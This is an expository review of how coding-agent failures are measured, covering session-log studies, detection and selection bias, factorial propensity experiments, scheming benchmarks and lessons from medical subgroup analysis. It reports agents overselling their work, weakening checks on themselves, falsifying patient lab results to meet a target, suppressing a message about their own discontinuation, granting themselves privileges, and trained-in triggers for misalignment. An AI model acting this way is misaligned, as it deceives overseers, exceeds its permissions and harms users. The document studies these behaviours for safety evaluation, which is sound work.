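Session logs contain the developer's messages and the agent's actions, so they show more of the agent's behaviour than pull requests do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. The paper defines misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model extracted candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

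The kind of misalignment depended on where the agent ran. In command-line tools, where the developer types requests into a terminal, the agent broke a constraint in 49% of episodes, for example by turning a deliberately small database change into a full migration. In code editors, it did so in 32% of episodes. Faulty code was more common in editors, occurring in 23% of episodes compared with 8% in command-line tools.

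These percentages are shares of episodes, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a higher failure rate. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per developer message, and command-line sessions had 0.051. Multiplying these by the shares gives roughly 4.3 broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 at the command line. By this estimate, command-line agents broke constraints less often per message. Broken constraints make up half of their episodes mainly because the drop from editors to the command line was even larger for other complaints.

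In about 90% of all episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Among episodes that damaged something, the harm reached beyond the code, for example to a live website or the project's version history, in 41% of command-line cases and 16% of editor cases. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and that most command-line sessions are more recent. The difference in broken constraints persists within the larger of their two data sources, at 45% and 32%, but the differences in agents, tasks and dates could still explain it.

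### Does one bad session lead to another?

Tang and colleagues also compared consecutive sessions in the same repository. The probability of misalignment in a session was 0.519 if the previous session had at least one misalignment episode and 0.336 if it had none.

This could be because one bad session helps cause the next. An agent might leave a bug that causes problems for the next agent, or save a misleading note like those in the memory experiments of Liang and colleagues. But stable differences between repositories would produce the same numbers even if no session influenced another.

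Suppose that misalignment occurs in 20% of sessions in half of the repositories and in 62% of sessions in the other half, independently each time. A misaligned session is then more likely to come from a high-rate repository, with probability 0.62/(0.62 + 0.20) = 0.76. The probability of misalignment in the next session is

0.76 × 62% + 0.24 × 20% = 52%

After a session without misalignment, the probability of being in a high-rate repository is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.80) = 0.32, and the same calculation gives about a 34% chance of misalignment in another session from that repository. These results almost exactly match the observed figures. If stable differences between repositories fully explain the gap between the two figures, then that gap, 0.519 − 0.336 = 0.18, is the ICC of misalignment when each session is coded as 0 or 1.

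Comparing sessions further apart could help separate the two explanations. If the differences are stable, the gap should be just as wide between the first session and the third, or the tenth. If each session depended only on the one before it, the gap would shrink to 0.18², or about 3 percentage points, by the third session. Real repositories may well show a mixture, since a broken setup can last for weeks before someone repairs it. Operational errors, such as wrong file paths and malformed commands, were the most persistent type. In pairs of consecutive misaligned sessions, one operational error followed another about four times as often as expected by chance.

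Even a stable difference between codebases need not come from the code. Longer sessions are more likely to include at least one episode, and some developers complain more readily than others. If a repository's main developer complains readily, the repository will look persistently bad.

### Rare failures and a single user

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) supplied just over a quarter of those sessions and has since tripled in size. The paper describes almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 repositories. The users had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against it on 50.2% of prompts. Pushback varied by topic, reaching 74% for work on user interfaces and for debugging version-control metadata. The metadata figure may largely reflect one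 project, because 61% of the prompts on that topic came from Entire's own repository.

Pushback is common enough to compare across topics, but serious misconduct is much rarer. In August 2026, researchers published an analysis of about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from their own work with coding agents. They looked for two kinds of unsanctioned behaviour. Overselling means reporting work as more complete or better tested than it was, and monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Baumann and colleagues report severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

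These two averages are nearly equal, but almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user. At a rate of 1.9%, 1,000 sessions would include 19 cases, about nine of them from this user. If the user contributed only a small part of the sessions, the rate for everyone else was close to 1%. As with the company that had two bad codebases, one source accounts for a large part of the total.

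The researchers suggest that this user's sessions may stand out because they contained explicit rules about code review, so the agent did not necessarily behave worse for this user. Many coding sessions have no review step or monitoring, so monitor evasion cannot occur in them. If, for example, only a fifth of sessions had a check that applied, a rate of 1.9% across all sessions would be 9.5% in those sessions.

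### New and experienced users

Anthropic can observe far more users than a public dataset contains. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

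Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate even in their first week. Following the same users over time would show how much their habits changed.

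The difference in supervision affects failure rates even if the agent proposes the same actions to everyone. If a beginner refuses a harmful command, the failure doesn't happen and won't appear in a log of completed actions. An experienced user who has switched off approvals may notice the same command only after it has run. Manual approval is probably a weak filter, though, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so the figures of 20% and 40% describe an earlier version of the product.

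Users' knowledge of the task is also related to how often sessions succeed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, using signs such as how precise the user's directions were and who corrected whom. The rating describes the user's expertise in that task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a novice. The comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

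Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices may run fewer tests and commit less, which would lower their score even if the agent did equally good work. This is less of a concern with a looser measure that doesn't require hard evidence, where the gap is still substantial. On that measure, 23% of novice sessions did not succeed even partially, compared with 8% to 9% of the rest.

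These results are somewhat circular because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user may look less competent when the agent keeps making mistakes. The data also average only 1.7 sessions per person, so they can show differences between kinds of users but are poorly suited to estimating how much individual users differ, which requires repeated sessions with the same person.

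### Why detection varies

All of these records share a measurement problem. A failure can enter them only if the setting makes it possible and someone, or some program, detects it. Ignoring false alarms, the recorded rate is a product of three quantities:

recorded rate = r × f × d

Here r is the share of sessions in which the failure is possible, for instance because the user has set a rule that the agent could break. The second factor, f, is how often the agent fails in those sessions, and d is the probability that a failure leaves a trace in the data. Only f describes the agent's behaviour, but all three can vary by user. Two invented users show how misleading the product can be:

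| | Casual user | Careful user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a rule to break (r) | 20% | 90% |
| Failure rate in those sessions (f) | 10% | 5% |
| Failures the user objects to (d) | 30% | 80% |
| Recorded rate | 0.6% | 3.6% |

The agent breaks the careful user's rules half as often as the other user's, yet the log records six times as many failures for the careful user. A multilevel model fitted to such data would correctly estimate a large variance between users, but it wouldn't show that the agent behaved better with the user who appears worse off. More sessions wouldn't help, because they would only make the recorded rates more precise.

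Some researchers have noticed that users may affect both how an agent behaves and how visible that behaviour is in the data. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the writer says that his habit of giving agents large, hard-to-check tasks probably makes misbehaviour both "more common and more visible". In Anthropic's study of expertise, people in management had the highest rate of verified success on coding tasks, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

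Detection also varies by type of failure. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction but may silently fix a small bug in their editor. The data would then overstate how often agents break constraints relative to how often they write faulty code. If silent fixes are easier in an editor than in a terminal, they also somewhat distort the contrast between the two settings.

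An automatic detector does not depend on users' complaints. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on the files that each commit changed. Commits in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the agent and the user both wrote code and 0.12 where the user wrote all of it. The weaknesses Semgrep can find still depend on the codebase. One rule about GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds and tests, produced 33% of the findings, and a repository that does not use the service cannot trigger it.

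### Who appears in the logs

Entire and SpecStory (Tang and colleagues' other source) only cover people who choose to use them and publish the recordings. This leaves out most company code and over-represents early adopters. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire's own repository, whose developers presumably know the tool unusually well.

Data from people who opt in to sharing it can give a different picture of the same product. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, users interrupted more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while Claude Code asked in about 3%. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. Differences in dates and definitions may contribute to these gaps.

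Entire also misses some failures because it publishes a session only when the user commits code. If the user gives up and discards everything, no record appears. The recorded sessions had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimated that the true average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were missing and would have scored zero, and 51.2 if 30% were missing.

A log tied to commits would omit sessions abandoned before any code was written, and this loss is unlikely to be equal for all users. In Anthropic's data, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An opt-in dataset tied to commits would therefore understate novices' failures the most and make users look more alike than they are.

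Averages from records of real use change with the mix of contributors. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents may explain some of the rise. But Claude Code's share of the sessions also fell from 85% to 69%, and most of the repositories were new to the dataset, so the rise does not measure progress in a fixed set of settings.

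### Why the records do not show causes

Even a complete log with perfect detection would not show what would have happened with another agent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, part of a database of AI measurements, calls the dataset observational because exactly one system answered each prompt. No one assigned the systems at random, either. Users may save a stronger model for harder problems, which would make it look worse, and a company may allow only one agent to work on its most sensitive code.

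*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that combining data from different agents can reverse a result. The study covers 71,677 pull requests from six agents in a later version of AIDev. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests that had a line in the commit message crediting a co-author and 77.5% of the others, so the line seems to go with a merge rate 21.8 percentage points lower. But Codex produced half of all the pull requests, had a merge rate of 83% and almost never included the line. Without Codex, the merge rate was 23.7 points higher with the line than without it.

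This reversal is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data changes direction within its parts. Removing Codex did not reveal the line's true effect either. Copilot's pull requests showed a gap of 41.9 points in favour of the line. Within the same repositories the gap was 35.4 points, and among pull requests with more than one commit it was −1.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Copilot's pull requests without the line were mostly single-commit drafts. Each adjustment removed a difference in the kind of work being compared. Without commit counts, the data would have supported a large but spurious effect.

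Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by following repositories before and after a change. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used difference-in-differences to study the adoption of coding agents. This method takes the change in repositories that adopted an agent and subtracts the change in similar repositories that did not, which removes any trend common to both. Relative to the comparison group, monthly commits rose by 36% in 401 repositories where the agent was the first visible AI tool, and by 3% in 117 that already used an AI-assisted editor.

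This is evidence that the effect differs between the two groups, whereas the studies above mostly concern differences in level. The gap between the groups is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Code complexity, however, rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%, and those estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the increases differ.

The comparison still rests on the assumption that, without an agent, adopters would have followed the same trend as the other repositories. Agarwal and colleagues found isolated differences in code complexity and in warnings from automated code checks before adoption, which count against this assumption. The two groups of adopters also differed in popularity as well as in their earlier tools. The median repository had 68 stars in the group new to AI and 423 in the other. More popular projects may review changes more strictly,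 which could limit the gain in commits whether or not their developers had used AI before.

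## What experiments show when the user or situation is changed

Records of real use don't show whether an agent behaves differently because of the setting or because people give it different tasks there. A tester can find out by randomly assigning the value of one feature of the setting and keeping everything else the same. But a setting has many features, and serious failures are usually too rare for a tester to study each feature in a separate experiment.

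### Varying many features in the same runs

A factorial design varies several features, called factors, at once. Before each run, the tester picks each factor's value at random, independently of the others. One run might have a deadline, no human reviewer and a cluttered folder, while the next has no deadline, a reviewer and a tidy folder. To estimate the deadline's effect, the tester compares all the runs with a deadline to all the runs without one. Reviewers and cluttered folders are about equally common in both groups, so they cannot explain a difference.

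A factorial design is efficient because every run counts toward the estimate for every factor. Suppose a tester has twelve yes-or-no factors and 1,300 runs. Changing one factor at a time would mean splitting the runs into a baseline group and one group for each factor, with 100 runs in each. Each comparison would then use only 200 runs, instead of the full 1,300 in a factorial design. If the agent fails about 10% of the time, the factorial design reduces the standard error of each effect from 4.2 percentage points to 1.7.

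Changing one factor at a time gives its effect in a single baseline scenario, while a factorial design gives its average effect across all combinations of the other factors. Data from a factorial design can also show whether one factor's effect depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, the data can show whether the deadline matters more when nobody reviews the work.

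*SWE-Shift* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by saving the state of a coding agent's work partway through a task and continuing from it twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change to the workspace. Across 17 coding-agent systems, agents often failed after the change on tasks they completed without it.

### Twelve factors and 23 models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used a factorial design to study unsanctioned behaviour. It varied 12 factors in 11 test environments and collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models. In one environment, an assistant that sorts Slack messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of AI chips, and the model may fail to send it.

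Six of the factors are strategic, meaning they affect what an AI with its own goals would gain from misbehaving. They include whether the model's instructions give it a goal, whether the company's plans conflict with that goal, whether someone plans to replace the AI and whether a person will review its actions. The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions to act independently or to consult people, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

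The analysis is a logistic regression, which the researchers fitted with HiBayES:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(M, E) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability that language model M takes the unsanctioned action in environment E. The intercept b(M, E) gives each pair of model and environment its own general level. Each factor F adds c to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a constant called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

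UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found the largest effects from four factors: a stated goal, a goal conflict, an instruction to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and an instruction about acting independently. The first two had effects of roughly a factor of 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. In 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect on one model in one environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour.

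Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions, though they note that their scenarios also mentioned consequences less prominently. Strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of the explained variation in most models. That share depends on which factors are included, so it is less informative than the individual effects.

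### How far the effects differ

The regression needs a separate intercept for each environment because failure rates varied so much between them. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in any of its 5,309 runs across ten of the 11 environments. In the eleventh, where it had to flag an incorrect automated decision while compiling a security review, it failed in 678 of 2,248 runs, or 30%. Some of those failures may come from confusion about the task. Weighting the environments equally gives an average of 2.7%, which is far from the rate in any of them.

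The pooled regression's intercepts allow for different baseline levels, but it estimates a single effect for each factor across all the models and environments it covers. If a goal conflict tripled the odds in half of the environments and did nothing in the others, the pooled odds ratio would be about 1.7, which would look like a moderate effect everywhere.

The paper's appendices contain evidence that the effects vary. Much of the goal-conflict result comes from the chip-purchase environment. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send the email unless there was a goal conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 53% of its runs in this environment, and about three quarters of runs included a conflict, so its failure rate with a conflict must have been around 70%. In many of these cases the model asked the user to confirm the request first, which may be reasonable.

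Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without this environment and three others where the behaviour might have an innocent explanation. The effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The finding that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict therefore depends heavily on a few environments.

More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. The effect would look small if averaged across all the models.

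The study did little to test how factors interact. One exploratory check found no significant evidence that the consequences of misbehaving mattered more when the model had a stated goal or no oversight. The researchers did not test interactions further, partly because they expected many to average out across models and environments. But an interaction that averages out can still matter to a firm that uses one model in one environment.

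A better regression would give each language model its own sensitivity to each factor and let that sensitivity vary between environments. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this in a footnote, but say it would take many more environments than they could build. Their 11 environments come from only six basic scenarios, which is too few to estimate precisely how much an effect varies.

### Scenarios tuned until they fail

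The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This risks circular analysis, where researchers select a scenario because of its result and then use that result as evidence about the cause.

Suppose a scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI is written in 20 wordings. The agent's failure rate averages 5% but reaches 30% in one wording, because of a quirk in how that wording combines with the shutdown plan. A researcher removes the plan from this wording and runs it again. If the plan makes no difference on average and the quirk disappears with the edit, the expected failure rate is about 5%. The researcher sees a 25-point drop and concludes that the agent was trying to preserve itself.

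However, changing the company's name might have lowered the rate just as much. When a scenario has been tuned until the model fails, any later change tends to make the model look safer. Extra runs do not solve this problem, because the drop is real for this particular wording but cannot be attributed to shutdown plans in general.

To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so they were not tuning for one particular combination. But they deliberately drew some conditions more often, such as goal conflict, which they expected to produce more failures, so their tuning still favoured those conditions somewhat. They acknowledge this bias but do not consider it a major limitation.

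The problem looks more serious in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a study of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers built 400 scenarios with four factors: a long-term goal, pressure to pursue it, hints about how to do so, and oversight. Across five agents, the long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming. But the researchers had kept a candidate scenario only if at least one of four models schemed when given a long-term goal and a light hint. Removing the goal from scenarios chosen this way should reduce scheming even if goals had no special influence. Scheming rose sharply with a goal in all five agents, so the goal probably does matter, but the selection probably exaggerates its effect.

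The same study found that added prompt text affects some models more than others. With light hints, Qwen models schemed in nearly every scenario, whereas OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini reached similarly high rates only with detailed hints. Oversight did not reliably reduce scheming, and in several closed models, monitoring the agent's actions but not its reasoning increased it.

### What an agent knows about its user

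Personal information about the user can change how an agent treats a request. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* describes an experiment with AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks, together with harmless counterparts. Agents received the same tasks with no information about the user, a short biography, or the biography and a mental health disclosure. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

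The biography generally made agents refuse more and do less harm. The disclosure often moved results further in the same direction, but the added effect was modest and not always significant after correction for multiple tests. Agents also refused more of the harmless tasks. People who mention a mental health condition might therefore get less help with ordinary work, which a test with no user information would miss.

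The researchers also tried a simple jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak sharply increased harm and could weaken or cancel the protection that the personal information gave. So the effect of a biography depends on whether the user is trying to misuse the agent.

### Similar tasks, different failure rates

An agent's assigned role may matter as much as its user. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios that put agents under pressure to reach a performance target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 patients in the database are eligible. One model overwrote the lab results of the other 25 so that they would pass the screening. A panel of language models judged whether each run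 contained an intentional violation. Across the 12 models tested, the violation rate ranged from 0% to 62.8%.

In two of the scenarios, the agent does nearly the same work. It analyses experimental data, checks whether the results meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. The violation rate was 66.7% when the report was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. Each rate comes from at most 24 runs, and the paper highlights this pair because the rates differ so much, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

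Li and colleagues suggest that the institutional framing may be responsible. This is possible, but the two scenarios differ in their files and instructions as well as the role, and any of these differences could have contributed. A factorial experiment could separate their effects by assigning both roles to the same files.

The benchmark does include a controlled comparison within each scenario. One version of the prompt demands the target result, while the other only describes it as desirable. The files and tools stay the same. Pooling the 12 models gives 473 complete pairs of runs:

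| | No violation when the result is desirable | Violation when the result is desirable |
|---|---|---|
| No violation when the prompt demands the result | 284 | 30 |
| Violation when the prompt demands the result | 50 | 109 |

Demanding the result raised the violation rate from 29.4% to 33.6%. The outcome changed in 80 of the 473 pairs, with a violation only under the demand in 50 and only without it in 30. Each model ran each version only once, so some of these changes are probably due to run-to-run variation. Repeated runs would show in which scenarios the demand really increases violations and in which it reduces them.

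### Ordinary errors

Errors in an agent's environment can also lead to unsafe behaviour, even when no one applies pressure. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and simulated common errors, such as a missing file or an unavailable web page. Agents showed unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%). The errors could have raised this rate by at most 65 percentage points, and by less if agents also behaved unsafely in the error-free versions of the tasks.

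The response to an error depended heavily on the scaffold, even with the same model. When GPT-5 got a "not found" error on a web page, it tried to contact other people without authorisation in 65 of 120 runs with the HAL Generalist Agent scaffold, 40 with Codex, eight with Magentic-One and none with Claw Code. Magentic-One did much worse when the system denied permission to read a file: the agent gave itself extra privileges in 14 of 18 runs, compared with six for Codex and one each for HAL and Claw Code. A firm that compared scaffolds using only broken web pages would have missed this weakness.

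### Contexts that resemble the training data

A factorial experiment can only measure the factors its designers include, and training may make a model sensitive to features nobody would think to vary. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Conditional misalignment* by deliberately training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asking them eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly.

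On ordinary versions of the questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made it resemble the insecure code in training, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. If 7% of the prompts in a safety test used this format, GPT-4o's average would be about 2%, and nearly all the misaligned answers would come from those prompts.

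The trigger can be much less obvious than a coding format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which a fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. Afterwards, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

These results show that a test using ordinary chat questions could miss a failure that appears mainly in coding contexts, where coding agents spend most of their time. They are not evidence that released coding agents have such triggers, because the experiments tested chat answers rather than agent runs and used artificial training data.

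### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Researchers can also alter the codebase. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (August 2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues tested whether agents still fix bugs when the code looks different but behaves the same. Their software makes 14 kinds of change, including swapping the branches of conditions, renaming local variables and inserting code that never runs. Before each run, the project's tests had to give the same results on the rewritten code as on the original.

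The study tested four models, each with two scaffolds, on 54 tasks from two benchmarks. For each task, every combination of model and scaffold made 20 runs on the original code and one run on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. Comparing the original and rewritten code for each combination on each benchmark gave 16 comparisons. The success rate was lower on the rewritten code in 13 of them, but significantly lower in only six, and the largest drop was 6.7 percentage points.

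That drop occurred with Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder bug fixes, and three of the tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. This works out to an average drop of roughly 39 points on those three tasks and 2.5 points on the other 23. Picking the three largest drops after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, because the result for any one task is very noisy with 20 runs per version.

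The choice of tasks may also have inflated the drop for Opus. Mahmud and colleagues selected tasks that Opus could solve, so that its success rate had room to fall. As with scenarios tuned to fail, Opus may be able to solve some of these tasks only in their original form, and almost any rewrite would then make them harder. This would not explain the results for the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.2 with the other.

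A more thorough rewrite had larger effects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed names throughout each project, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Changing names had the largest effect. On its own, it lowered three of the models' success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, whereas rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2.0. The 14.4-point drop came from the fourth model, which they tested only on 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of having leaked into training data.

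Agents sometimes compensated by taking more actions. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost 6.0 points with the full rewrite, while its average number of actions per task rose from 46 to 100. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix, a difference a tester would have missed by recording only success.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drops largely to familiarity. If an agent has learned a project's names during training, changing them removes an advantage it would not have in a private codebase. To check this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. Its success rate stayed at 17.3% after the full rewrite, but fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

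This suggests that rewriting has a larger effect for familiar codebases, but the check is weak. If the success rate on the new tasks had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have dropped to about 13%, a difference of only four or five tasks out of 110, which chance could easily hide.

### What constructed scenarios can establish

Researchers chose or built the scenarios in all of these experiments, so the results do not show how often failures happen in real use. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot estimate incident rates in deployment. In *Propensity Inference*, 21% of runs contained unsanctioned behaviour, but this figure depends on how much the researchers tuned each environment and how often they sampled it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 30% of the runs that the researchers checked, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed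 at least some suspicion that it was being tested.

The usual reply is that such experiments identify which features affect behaviour. UK AISI gives the example of an AI that deletes messages. If a clearer instruction stops the deletions, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation, but if deletions increase when the AI's goals conflict with people's, misalignment becomes more likely. A firm can then check whether its own deployments contain those features. It would not need a realistic failure rate from the experiment if the odds ratio were the same there as in ordinary work. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 20% in a tuned scenario to 27%, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary work to 1.5 in 10,000.

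This reply is only partly convincing, because it assumes that the effect carries over from the constructed scenario to ordinary work. The effect of goal conflict on the more capable models changed greatly when Järviniemi and colleagues left out four of their environments, so its size in a firm's codebase is hard to predict. Its direction is more dependable because it was consistent across models and environments. These experiments are therefore more useful for identifying features to examine than for predicting how much each one will matter.

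Another response is to test agents in real codebases. *AutoHoney* describes software that places honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, in production codebases. For instance, an agent might get a chance to sabotage an oversight mechanism and pass the change off as reorganising code. This removes much of the artificiality, but the researchers still decide how often the opportunities occur. To estimate how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work, they would also need records of how often such opportunities arise in that work.

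## Why subgroup findings often mislead

When an experiment finds an average effect, the obvious next step is to split the data into subgroups and see where the effect is larger or smaller. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and much of their experience is discouraging.

Their best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial in which 417 hospitals randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or dummy tablets. The trial also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group reported the results in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988). Within five weeks, 804 of 8,587 patients in the aspirin group (9.4%) had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%). The researchers then divided the patients by star sign:

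| Patients | Change in the odds of death with aspirin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −23% | 4 |
| Born under Gemini or Libra | +9% | 13 |
| Born under the other ten signs | −28% | 5 |

The researchers did not believe that star signs change how aspirin works, and they included the analysis by star sign as a warning about subgroup findings. They advised using the overall result as the best estimate for every sign.

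An interaction test, which checks whether a treatment's effect differs between subgroups, would not have revealed the error. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is √(13² + 5²) ≈ 14. The gap is therefore about 2.7 times its standard error. If there were no real difference, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.008. But the researchers evidently picked these two signs after seeing the results. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so chance alone would produce an average of 66 × 0.008 ≈ 0.5 pairs with a gap this large.

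Two other subgroups in ISIS-2 differed from the remaining patients by about as much as the star-sign subgroups did. Aspirin appeared not to reduce deaths among people with diabetes or among people who had already had a heart attack. These results are harder to dismiss than the star-sign result because a doctor could easily think of a reason for either one. But another trial had hinted at the opposite pattern for diabetes, and in ISIS-2 itself aspirin clearly prevented further heart attacks in patients who had already had one.

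### More tests, more false positives

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a test for a difference that does not exist has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. Subgroups usually overlap, since the same patient can be old, female and diabetic, which makes the chance somewhat lower. Overlap doesn't change the expected number of false positives, which for 20 tests is still 20 × 0.05 = 1.

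The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant, and the chance of any false positive falls to about 5%. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Both methods make real differences harder to detect.

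*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), a manual for judging subgroup claims, describes a trial of surgery to clear narrowed neck arteries. The surgery seemed to help less if patients were taking only a low dose of aspirin, but the researchers had tested more than 20 patient characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. When a later trial assigned the aspirin dose at random, the results pointed the other way.

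The number of tests is often larger than it looks, because researchers can also choose among outcomes, time points and cut points. In a breast cancer trial described in the manual, the researchers tried different cut points on a score of chromosome damage and used the one that produced the biggest difference. Each cut point they tried was in effect another test, but a reader would see only one subgroup analysis.

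### Significant in one group but not in another

Suppose a team estimates that a new instruction lowers an agent's failure rate by 5 percentage points in both Python and Go projects. The team ran more Python tasks, so the standard error is 2 points for Python and 4 for Go. Only the Python result is statistically significant, because it is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the Go result is 1.25. The team might report that the instruction works in Python but not in Go, although the two estimates are identical.

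This mistake is easy to make even with equal subgroups. Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. If they split such a trial into two equal halves with the same true effect, each half has only about 51% power. The chance that exactly one half is significant is then

2 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 50%

An interaction test avoids the problem by comparing the two effects directly. The estimated difference between the Python and Go effects is zero, with a standard error of √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 points.

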